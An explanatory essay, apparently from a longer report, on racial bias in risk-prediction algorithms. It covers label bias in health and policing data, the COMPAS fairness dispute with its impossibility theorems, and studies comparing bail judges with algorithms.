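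The algorithm did not use race. It was trained to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, those costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. The Black patients' blood test results and blood pressure readings were also worse.

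This happened because Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. A score that predicted cost accurately therefore understated how ill Black patients were compared with white patients. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

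They then trained three models of their own in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
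| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share. It found fewer of the most expensive patients and more of the sickest.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The new label may also be flawed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that medical records miss illness among people with poor access to care, and a count of diagnosed conditions would miss it too.

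The study shows that doctors corrected little of the bias when they had the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent. The study can't show whether doctors working without the algorithm would have chosen more fairly.

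### Collecting past cases

A model fitted for the greatest overall accuracy follows the patterns of the largest group in its data. Mayson cites research in which COMPAS was less accurate for Hispanic defendants than for white ones, possibly because the data included fewer Hispanic defendants. Builders can collect more cases from a small group or give its cases extra weight.

Bias in how officials produced the records is harder to deal with. Mayson argues that if an event happened more often to Black people in the past, an accurate model will forecast it more often for them in the future. She thinks the same is true of judges' forecasts, which also draw on the past, but less precisely. She concludes that giving up algorithms would make the inequality harder to see without reducing it.

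Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, reply that biased officials can also push a model in the opposite direction. Their main example is police searches. Suppose police stop 100 white and 100 Black people whose recorded facts are identical. In each group, 50 people behave suspiciously in a way that officers notice but do not write down. Of those 50, 20 are carrying something illegal, as are 5 of the other 50. The officers search every Black person but only the suspicious white people.

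The true rate is 25 percent in both groups. The model's estimate depends on what its builder asks it to predict.

| What the model predicts | Cases used | Estimate for white people | Estimate for Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds something | People searched | 40% | 25% |
| Whether officers search | Everyone stopped | 50% | 100% |
| Whether officers search and find something | Everyone stopped | 20% | 25% |

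A model trained on the results of searches rates Black people as less risky than white people because the officers were biased. They searched many Black people who had given them no cause for suspicion, which lowered the success rate of those searches. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. A model that predicts the officers' decisions copies their bias. The bias also remains if the builder assumes that everyone who wasn't searched was carrying nothing, because this wrongly clears the five white people whom the officers missed.

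Bias reversal requires that outcomes are known only for the people officials selected, that officials held one group to a different standard, and that they acted on useful information missing from the data. The model must also learn from actual outcomes, and those outcomes must be recorded accurately. If officers planted evidence on Black people, for example, bias reversal might not occur.

Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on records of New York police stops from 2008 to 2013. They took stops that included a search and deleted some of the searches to create datasets with different amounts of bias against Black people. As the bias increased, a model trained on search results placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two labels placed more there.

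The result also applies when bias produces fewer records, as in hiring. A prejudiced manager who hires only outstanding Black applicants creates data in which Black employees do unusually well. Similarly, if a judge releases Black defendants only when a relative promises to drive them to court, those defendants will return more often than their files would suggest, and a model trained on their records may underestimate the risk of others with similar files. The builders of the PSA faced this kind of selection too. But Rambachan and Roth show that in a race-blind model, such as the PSA, selection can either lower or raise Black defendants' predicted risk, depending on whether the borderline Black cases look, on paper, more like typical Black cases or typical white ones.

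Mayson describes a different fault from Rambachan and Roth, so both arguments can be right. Hers applies when the label is skewed or the groups' rates really differ, while theirs applies when the label is accurate and bias affected only who entered the data. A bail tool that predicts arrest could have both faults, and theory alone can't settle which is larger. Either way, researchers who compare models with judges have to correct for the missing outcomes.

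### Choosing the inputs

Builders of criminal risk tools leave out race, but criminal history and age can act as proxies for it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants, so the PSA will more often add its two points for youth to the scores of Black defendants. Chicago police used a Strategic Subjects List to rank people by their risk of involvement in a shooting. *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (Huq, 2019) reports that the list used eight facts, none of them race or gender, yet critics quickly condemned it for directing disproportionate attention at African American men.

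Deleting the proxies too would remove more of the gap. But if police arrest Black people more often, the facts that predict arrest will also be linked to race, and a model without them will predict arrest badly. Mayson argues that if arrest is a poor label, builders should stop predicting it.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes checking what a recidivism model has learned by testing whether it predicts rearrest better than it predicts something it is not supposed to measure, such as the defendant's race or whether the defendant is under 25. A model that fails the age test may do little more than identify young people.

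Leaving race out can also hide the fact that another input means different things for Black and white people. Mayson once worked as a public defender in New Orleans, where police arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things." Three past arrests were therefore a bad sign in a white man but suggested little about a Black man. If police made arrests for 30 percent of a white man's offences and 45 percent of a Black man's, three arrests would point to about ten offences by the white man and fewer than seven by the Black man. A race-blind model would score their records the same. Mayson suggests letting the model use race, so that it can give a Black man's arrests less weight.

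That remedy needs a label that policing has not skewed. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use neighbourhoods to explain the difficulty. Suppose two men have equally long arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed area. If the area itself has little to do with how much people offend, the man who lives there has probably committed fewer crimes, because each was more likely to end in an arrest. But police are more likely to catch him if he offends again, so a model trained on arrests will use his address to raise his score. Adding the address makes the model better at predicting arrest but worse at predicting crime.

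Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a general condition for when an input does this kind of harm in models of a simple form. Among people who are alike on the other inputs, the input must be linked to more of the recorded outcome but less of the true one, or the reverse. The address therefore helps if living in the area is a strong enough sign of offending. They illustrated the condition with 25,918 felony arrests from one large American county, but they had to simulate who really reoffended, so the results show only what follows from different assumptions about crime.

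They tested the idea against a recorded outcome in health data, using a synthetic version of Obermeyer's patient records built to resemble the originals. They trained two models to predict cost, one using 128 facts about current health and the other using 150 facts, including past costs and demographic details such as race. The 128-fact model selected more high-need patients and more Black patients at every programme size they tried.

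When the label is accurate, leaving a group trait out of the model can harm that group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that risk tools that ignore gender can overpredict reoffending by women. Suppose that, among people with a certain criminal record, 40 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women reoffend, and that men make up 80 percent of the cases. A model that ignores gender gives everyone with that record a score of 37 percent, which is 3 points too low for the men and 12 points too high for the women.

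Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found a similar effect when they left race out of a diabetes prediction based on a national health survey of 18,000 people. A model based on age and body mass index underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. Nearly 14 percent of Asian patients would have missed a screening test that was likely to benefit them, while about 9 percent of white patients would have had one they didn't need.

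### Fitting the weights and setting the threshold

A computer fits the weights by searching for the values that bring the predictions closest to the label. In a simple checklist such as the PSA, each fact counts the same for everyone, even if it predicts better for one group than another. Mayson cites developers who found that past misdemeanour convictions were a weaker sign of future serious arrest for people of colour than for white people, but the PSA adds a point for such a conviction whatever the person's race.

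A builder can drop an input like this or replace it. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission switched from past arrests to past convictions because the predictive value of arrests differed so much by race, and it accepted a less accurate model as a result. Fitting separate weights for each race could preserve accuracy but would use race openly. Starr, the critic of demographic sentencing factors, has described a general consensus that this would be unconstitutional.

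Finally, someone must decide which scores count as high. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that data can't determine whether the threshold should be a 20 percent risk or a 45 percent risk. The choice also affects the racial gap. In the arrest example, suppose the model's only input is each person's group, so everyone in group A scores 6 percent and everyone in group B scores 9 percent. A threshold of 5 percent flags everyone, a threshold of 8 percent flags all of group B and none of group A, and a threshold of 10 percent flags nobody.

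In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) argue that a decision maker who cares about fairness should correct for bias by adjusting the selection threshold, not by changing the model. In their example, an employer predicts applicants' performance reviews, which prejudiced managers may have skewed. The employer should use every input that helps rank applicants accurately within each group, including race, and then set a lower threshold for the group whose reviews were too harsh.

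This is compatible with the finding that extra inputs can do harm, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Rambachan and colleagues assume someone who has a view of how the label is biased and is free to adjust for it, while Zanger-Tishler and colleagues consider a builder who takes the scores at face value.

In the arrest example, a threshold of 6 percent for group A and 9 percent for group B would treat people alike when they are equally likely to offend. But it would also hold people with the same score to different standards because of their race, which is disparate treatment. Mayson would rather change how courts respond to a high score, so that they offer support more often than they order detention. An inflated score would then do less damage, although one that is too low could keep someone from getting help, as happened to Black patients at the hospital.

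## The COMPAS dispute over what makes a score fair

Anyone with a tool's past scores and the later arrest records can check whose risk it misjudged, as ProPublica reporters did for COMPAS in 2016. The dispute that followed was more about which statistics should be used to judge fairness than about whether ProPublica's figures were correct.

### What ProPublica found in Broward County

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens with two arrests in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record, and a friend grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted tools. The goods in each case were worth about $80. COMPAS scored Borden 8 out of 10 and Prater 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for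 a warehouse burglary.

To see whether this was a pattern, the reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the people assessed before trial, and looked up their later records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, including for misdemeanours but not for traffic tickets or missed court dates. The term has this meaning throughout the dispute, so the problems with using arrest as a label apply throughout as well. COMPAS classes scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, and the reporters counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk.

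They calculated error rates for 7,214 people. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom COMPAS had rated higher risk. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS had rated low risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
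| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people, and among those who did, it rated white people as lower risk far more often than Black people. The choice of cut-off doesn't explain the gap. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, the false positive rate was 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants.

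*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly applied its two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend. The data therefore include too many reoffenders, which inflates the second and last rows of the table. The false positive rates should be unaffected, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

### The company's reply

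Northpointe, as Equivant was then called, pointed to the last row. Among people whom COMPAS rated higher risk, similar shares of each group reoffended, so the rating meant much the same for Black and white defendants. Other researchers, led by Anthony Flores, found that the scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed on ProPublica's data that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race. She also confirmed the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica had reported, and found that it remained among people with few earlier offences and among those facing only misdemeanour charges.

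COMPAS's miscalibration between men and women shows why calibration matters. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) show in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women in Broward County with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60 percent of the time. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5. A judge who took the scores at face value would jail some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

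### Why both sides were right

Chouldechova, a statistician, showed that the two findings are connected by a simple equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate.
- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and that 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other reoffend.

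| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone rated high risk, if 60% of them reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The first group has more reoffenders for the tool to identify, and at a fixed PPV it wrongly rates two people high-risk for every three reoffenders it identifies. Those false positives also come from a smaller pool of people who do not reoffend. So if base rates differ and a high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, either the false positive rates or the false negative rates must differ.

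Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping the PPV equal, would make COMPAS miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders instead of 28 percent. Northpointe could instead use a separate cut-off for each race and let the PPV differ. She thinks this may be preferable in some cases, but it would be disparate treatment.

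If a court jailed everyone rated higher risk for 12 months and no one else, the gap in Broward's error rates would lead to unequal jail time among defendants who would not have reoffended. Black defendants in this group would serve an average of 5.4 months, and white defendants 2.8 months.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cut-off. The first of its three conditions is that the scores are calibrated as probabilities in each group, so that, for example, 30 percent of the people scored at 30 percent reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't reoffend do too. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the scores predict perfectly.

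In the proof, x is the average score of reoffenders and y is the average score of everyone else, and both are assumed to be the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). If prediction is imperfect, only one value of p satisfies this equation, so the groups must have the same base rate. With perfect prediction, x is 1 and y is 0, and the equation holds for any p. Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

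### The same arithmetic applies to judges

Both results also apply to human decisions. A judge who jails some defendants and releases others has a false positive rate, even if nobody has measured it. If, in each group, judges jailed 60 percent of the people who would reoffend, and 60 percent of those they jailed would have reoffended, their false positive rates in the example would be 40 and 17 percent, the same as the tool's. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem covers human decision makers.

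ProPublica didn't measure the error rates of Broward County's judges, so its finding can't show that COMPAS treated Black defendants worse than the judges would have without it.

The equation is consistent with judges and scores differing in how uneven their errors are. A judge's PPV might differ by race, and the gap in false positive rates depends on accuracy. If the PPV in the example rose to 0.9 and the FNR fell to 0.1, the false positive rates would be 10 and 4 percent, a gap of 6 points instead of 23. A more accurate person or formula can wrongly flag fewer people in both groups and also narrow the gap.

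Equal error rates don't prove good judgement either, because a judge who jailed people by tossing a coin would have a false positive rate of about 50 percent in every group.

### Which measure matters

The equation does not specify which kind of equality a fair forecast requires. It might be enough that a given score means the same thing for everyone. Or people who would behave the same way might be entitled to the same chance of a good result. These two standards correspond closely to risk-adjusted and outcome-adjusted disparity, respectively.

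Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates are a poor guide to fairness. They reason that if preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, a court should detain anyone whose chance of committing one is at least 50 percent, whatever group they belong to. Error rates will still differ whenever one group has more people above that threshold. To make them equal, the court would have to detain lower-risk people in one group or release higher-risk people in the other. This may not help the group it is meant to protect, because victims of violence usually know the offender and often live in the same community.

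Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give a medical example of how equalising error rates can hurt people in every group. In their diabetes data, screening benefits anyone whose risk is above 1.5 percent. If doctors follow that rule, they miss 1.7 percent of white patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1 percent of Asian patients who do. Doctors could equalise the two rates at 0.7 percent by screening white patients whose risk is above 0.9 percent and Asian patients whose risk is above 2.5 percent. Some white patients would then have tests they don't need, and some Asian patients would go without tests that would help them.

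A false positive rate can also fall for a bad reason. In the group with a 50 percent base rate, the tool wrongly flagged 200 of the 500 people who did not reoffend. If police arrested another 500 harmless people from that group and the tool correctly rated them all low risk, the false positive rate would fall from 40 to 20 percent. The original 200 would be no better off, and police would have arrested 500 people for little reason.

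The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He examines eleven measures proposed as requirements of fairness and argues that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration. He imagines two rooms, each with 100 people who hold coins of known bias. In room A, half the coins have a 90 percent chance of landing heads and half have a 10 percent chance. In room B, half have a 60 percent chance and half have a 40 percent chance. An algorithm reads each coin's bias and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 percent.

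The algorithm predicts as well as anyone could, and it ignores which room a person is in. On average, half the coins in each room land heads. Yet the false positive rate is 10 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B, because room B's coins are harder to predict. Hedden constructs a case in which a fair algorithm of this kind violates all ten other measures at once, even with equal base rates. He accepts that a violation may be evidence of unfairness, and that people can use a fair prediction unfairly.

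Critics doubt how far the coins resemble defendants. One reply, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that the measures aren't necessary for every system but argues that Hedden's case doesn't cover most systems in use today. A coin's bias is all there is to know about its next toss, whereas a COMPAS questionnaire captures only part of what affects a defendant's behaviour. If the questions suit one group better than another, somebody could have asked better ones, and unequal errors may be a sign of that.

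The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a different measure, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. As Hedden explains her view, the ratio can indicate how a tool trades one kind of mistake against the other, and it would be unfair to err towards caution with one group and towards leniency with another. In Broward County the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. But base rates affect this measure too. In the worked example the ratios are 1 and 0.43, although the tool finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its warnings are equally reliable. Hellman treats an unequal ratio only as possible evidence of unfairness, and on that reading Hedden's objection does not refute her measure.

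Calibration also has a serious weakness, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. Suppose half the applicants in a neighbourhood have a 5 percent chance of defaulting on a loan and the other half have a 35 percent chance. A bank that looks only at the address scores them all at 20 percent. If Black and white residents default at the same rate, the score is calibrated by race. But if the bank lends only to applicants who score below 15 percent, it will turn away every safe borrower there, and in a mostly Black neighbourhood most of them will be Black. A lender could do this deliberately by ignoring income and credit history. Calibration is therefore not enough unless the lender also makes a real effort to distinguish between individual applicants.

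Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that helps explain why the two camps disagree. They argue that a decision rule is unfair if it gives unequal prospects to people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes. For bail, the relevant feature depends on what justifies jailing someone. If it is the crime he would commit, everyone who would not commit one should face the same chance of jail, and ProPublica's measure is the right one. If it is the risk he poses on the available evidence, people with equal risk should get equal treatment, as Corbett-Davies and Goel say.

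The second answer fits bail better, since a court can act only on what it can know at the time. But it depends on the risk estimate being sound, and calibration against arrests can't establish that. Chouldechova notes that American police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes in 2015, so some of the "false positives" may have reoffended without being caught. If the chance of getting caught differs by race, both sides' figures could be misleading.

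Whichever measure of fairness one prefers should apply to people as well as scores. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* takes up this question of consistency. Someone who excuses unequal false positive rates in a score has no obvious reason to condemn a judge for the same gap. Anyone who does condemn the score for that gap should also want to know the judge's rates.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

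In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, the law professor Ignacio Cofone and the information systems researcher Warut Khern-am-nuai dispute the view that equalising outcomes must lead to more crime because it means moving away from the best forecast. They argue that a model that agrees less well with arrest records isn't necessarily worse at predicting crime. If the records exaggerate Black offending, a constraint that lowers Black defendants' scores may correct the error.

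They trained models on the Broward data and imposed two constraints, one at a time. The first required the model to rate equal shares of Black people and everyone else low risk. The second required equal error rates. Their published counts cover 1,244 people, of whom 441 reoffended. (The article uses "positive" for high risk in one place and low risk in another. The figures here follow its conclusion, where it means low risk.)

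| Model | Reoffenders rated high risk | Others rated high risk | Correct ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison, no constraint | 210 of 441 | 90 of 803 | 74% |
| Equal shares rated low risk | 20 of 441 | 3 of 803 | 66% |
| Second comparison, no constraint | 290 of 441 | 141 of 803 | 77% |
| Equal error rates as the aim | 180 of 441 | 39 of 803 | 76% |

The first constraint removed the racial gap by removing almost all the high ratings. The model rated 1,221 of the 1,244 people low risk, and rating everyone low risk would have been nearly as accurate, at 65 percent. There may be good reasons to jail far fewer people, but this doesn't correct for racial bias in arrests. Correcting for that bias would mean lowering Black defendants' scores relative to other people's. The model also identified only 8 of the 179 reoffenders who were not Black, down from 55 without the constraint, and over-policing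 of Black people is no reason to disregard arrests of other people.

The second comparison supports the article better. Overall accuracy barely changed, even when measured against arrests, and the number of people wrongly rated high risk fell from 141 to 39. But the number of reoffenders the model missed rose from 151 to 261, so whether the change did net harm depends on how one weighs needless detention against crime. The change also didn't fully equalise the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, the model still rated 7.5 percent of Black people high risk, compared with 2.7 percent of others.

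Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that a constraint could correct too much or too little. They say the correction doesn't reduce public safety if it is no larger than the bias in the arrest data, but they have no direct measure of that bias for Broward County. The bias may also vary by crime, since there is evidence that police made arrests for assault and robbery more often when the offender was white. Still, they are right that a constraint can make a score less accurate at predicting arrests without making it less accurate at predicting crime. They also cite research finding that a task usually has many equally accurate models, some with smaller racial gaps than others, which is a good reason to look for a model with smaller gaps before accepting any trade-off.

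Two other claims in the article are weaker. It reports that being Black raises a person's COMPAS score by 12 to 19 percent compared with otherwise similar people. The article says the analysis controlled for criminal history, but the listed variables include no count of earlier arrests or convictions, so the difference may partly reflect longer records. The article also reports that models like COMPAS amplify the bias in their data. But the data in that test were COMPAS's own scores, so the result shows that a second model trained to imitate COMPAS widened the gap in those scores, not that COMPAS widened a gap in the arrest records.

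Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also say courts would disadvantage minorities less without such a system, but they did not compare its ratings with any judge's decisions.

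## Judges and algorithms compared on the same bail cases

To test whether an algorithm would treat defendants more evenly than judges do, researchers need real cases, the judges' decisions in them, and a record of how each defendant would behave if released. Court files contain the cases and decisions, but they record behavior after release only for defendants whom judges released. Researchers therefore devote much of their work to getting around the missing outcomes.

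### Missing outcomes and mixed motives

The obvious way to handle this selective labels problem is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts.

Kleinberg and colleagues use a gang tattoo to show how estimates of missing outcomes can go wrong. Suppose judges know that a certain tattoo predicts trouble, and they never release a young man who has one. Outcomes are then known only for young men without the tattoo. A researcher who uses those outcomes to estimate what the jailed young men would have done if released will underestimate their risk, and may conclude that an algorithm was right to release them.

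Judges may also depart from an algorithm's ranking on purpose. A judge might correctly predict that a defendant is risky but release him anyway because jail would cost him his job. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term omitted payoff bias for the error of treating such a choice as a bad prediction. They studied bail instead of sentencing partly because the law gives bail judges few aims besides limiting risk.

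The way courts assign cases helps researchers estimate the missing outcomes. In New York, as in Miami and Philadelphia, chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so strict and lenient judges in the same courthouse and month see similar defendants. In a hypothetical example, a strict judge and a lenient judge each get 100 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 9 miss court. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 16 miss court. The 20 extra releases led to 7 more missed court dates, which is evidence of how some of the people the strict judge jailed would have behaved if released.

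Researchers can also estimate a range for the outcomes they can't observe. If none of the 20 people the lenient judge jailed would have missed court, the total for all 100 would be 16, and if all of them would have, it would be 36. Therefore, between 7 and 27 of the strict judge's 40 prisoners would have missed court.

To get a single estimate, researchers can extend the trend. The share of released people who miss court rises from 15 percent when a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants to 20 percent when a judge releases 80. If it keeps rising in a straight line, it reaches 25 percent when a judge releases everyone, which means 16 of the 40 people the strict judge jailed would have missed court. This estimate is more useful than the limits, but it depends on the trend continuing.

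### Re-ranking New York's defendants

Kleinberg and colleagues used 758,027 New York cases that led to a bail decision. They set aside about 203,000 for a final check, trained their model on 80 percent of the rest and tested it on the remaining 110,938. The model combines many small decision trees, which work like yes-or-no flowcharts. Each tree is built to correct the errors of the ones before it. The model uses the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but no other demographic information.

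The model predicts whether a defendant will miss court, because New York law required bail judges to consider only that risk. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for this outcome, so its headline figures for crime in New York measure missed court dates.

Judges released 73.6 percent of all defendants. They also released 48.5 percent of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released missed court. The judges may have misjudged these defendants, or they may have thought jail so harmful that they reserved it for people who posed even greater risks.

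Comparing lenient and stricter judges helps to separate these explanations. If judges rank defendants well and differ only in how much risk they accept, a stricter judge should jail the riskiest of the defendants a lenient judge would release. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The second group could have drawn all its extra detainees from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third of them came from that 12 percent.

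These extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent. Jailing the same number of people in order of the model's risk scores would have reduced them by 20.1 percent. This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed people would have behaved if released, because it only considers jailing more of the people whom the lenient judges released. It does assume that the lenient judges weren't unusually good at spotting unrecorded dangers. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on people whom the lenient judges had released, and it predicted the behaviour of people released by stricter judges about equally well.

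The researchers then simulated a court that released defendants in order of the model's predicted risk, starting with the lowest. Judges had jailed some of the people this court would release, so the researchers estimated their outcomes from those of similar people whom judges had released. For every 1,000 defendants, the judges released 736, of whom 113 missed court. If the court released the same number in the model's order, 85 would miss court, which is 24.7 percent fewer. Alternatively, the court could keep the number of missed court dates the same and jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people, according to the version that Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018.

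The filled-in outcomes are the weakest part of the simulation, so the researchers tested a worst case. They assumed that everyone the model would release beyond the most lenient judges' release rate would miss court. The model still reduced missed court dates by 14.4 percent. Most of its advantage came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes are therefore known.

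Other aims, such as accepting more missed court dates to prevent violence, don't seem to explain the judges' ranking either. The same simulated releases reduced new arrests by 11 percent and arrests for violent crime by 15 percent, even though the model was trained only on missed court dates.

The researchers found a somewhat smaller gain in data on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large American counties between 1990 and 2009. Here they counted both missed court dates and new arrests, and the model would have reduced the total by 18.8 percent while releasing the same share of defendants as the judges did. These records do not identify the judges, so the result depends more heavily on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released.

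The simulation assumes that judges would follow every recommendation. The New York judges also had an algorithmic recommendation already, based on a six-item checklist that included whether the defendant had a phone and a local address, but they seem to have given it little weight.

Part of the gain does not require machine learning. The New York model's gains were 25 percent larger than those from logistic regression, an older method, so logistic regression would have captured about four-fifths of them from the same detailed records.

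### Which judges make mistakes

Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York's judges as a group with one model, treating the judges as if they all had the same aims and equally good unrecorded information. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022), the economist Ashesh Rambachan dropped these assumptions and tested the judges one at a time. He first showed that without any assumptions, no pattern of releases can prove that a judge predicts badly, because the judge might have unusual values or know something that isn't in the file.

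His test therefore requires a researcher to specify which facts may affect a judge's values and which affect only the forecast. A judge might care about a defendant's race for its own sake, but treat an earlier missed court date only as a sign of risk. In that case, the test compares defendants of the same race. In the two-judge example, at most 27 of the strict judge's 40 prisoners (67.5 percent) would have missed court. If the judge also released a group of the same race with many past missed court dates, and 70 percent of them missed court again, then the judge freed a riskier group while jailing a safer one. No hidden information can justify both decisions.

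By this test, at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes about who would miss court. The true share may be higher, because the limits on the missing outcomes are not enough to reveal every mistake. The figure is a share of judges, although Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reported it as how much more accurate algorithms would be.

The judges made most of their mistakes on defendants who were clearly safe or clearly dangerous, because they did not distinguish sharply enough between the two groups. Rambachan simulated replacing the judges who made mistakes with an algorithm. He scored the results by combining the detention rate with the rate of missed court dates, using the least favourable assumptions about people in jail. When the algorithm decided only the clearly safe and clearly dangerous cases, the results equalled the judges' own or were up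 to 20 percent better. When it decided all of those judges' cases, the results depended on how much weight he gave each rate, and could be up to 25 percent worse.

This result supports a narrower conclusion than the New York simulation does. Some judges predict some cases badly, and an algorithm could help with those, but the evidence for letting it decide every case is weaker. Rambachan's test also provides little evidence about discrimination, because it compares defendants only with others of the same race.

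### Contests in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of missing outcomes by asking people to predict what past defendants did after release. In 2018, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that people with no legal training predicted reoffending about as accurately as statistical algorithms. If untrained people can match a tool like COMPAS, its value in court is doubtful.

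However, Dressel and Farid told the volunteers after each answer whether it was right, so they could learn as they went. A judge waits weeks or months to find out whether a defendant will come back. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. But the algorithms did better than people on three other datasets, and their lead was especially large when the volunteers received no feedback. The algorithms also did better when both they and the volunteers had more facts about each defendant.

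Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a second flaw, which makes the volunteers look better than they should. The volunteers read a short, tidy list of facts, all relevant to the prediction, while a judge has to pick those facts out of police reports, victims' statements and whatever happens in the courtroom. But the volunteers had no chance to use the informative details that a good judge might notice.

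According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the volunteers sometimes matched the algorithm on racial fairness and sometimes did worse. But the volunteers never met the defendants, so these comparisons can't measure how much a defendant's face or manner influences a judge.

### Who would be in jail

The New York simulation includes decisions that judges made face to face. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote in their 2017 abstract that the simulation's gains are possible "while also significantly reducing the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail." This is true of some versions of the simulation, but not of the model on its own. The table gives the working paper's figures. In every version, the number of people jailed is the same as under the judges.

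| Who decides | Reduction in missed court dates | Black share of people in jail | Hispanic share | Black or Hispanic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| Model, no constraint | 24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% | 90.1% |
| Model, same racial mix in jail as under judges | 24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| Model, equal release rates for all groups | 23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% | 82.0% |
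| Model, lower of the judges' share and the group's share of defendants | 22.7% | 48.8% | 31.6% | 80.4% |

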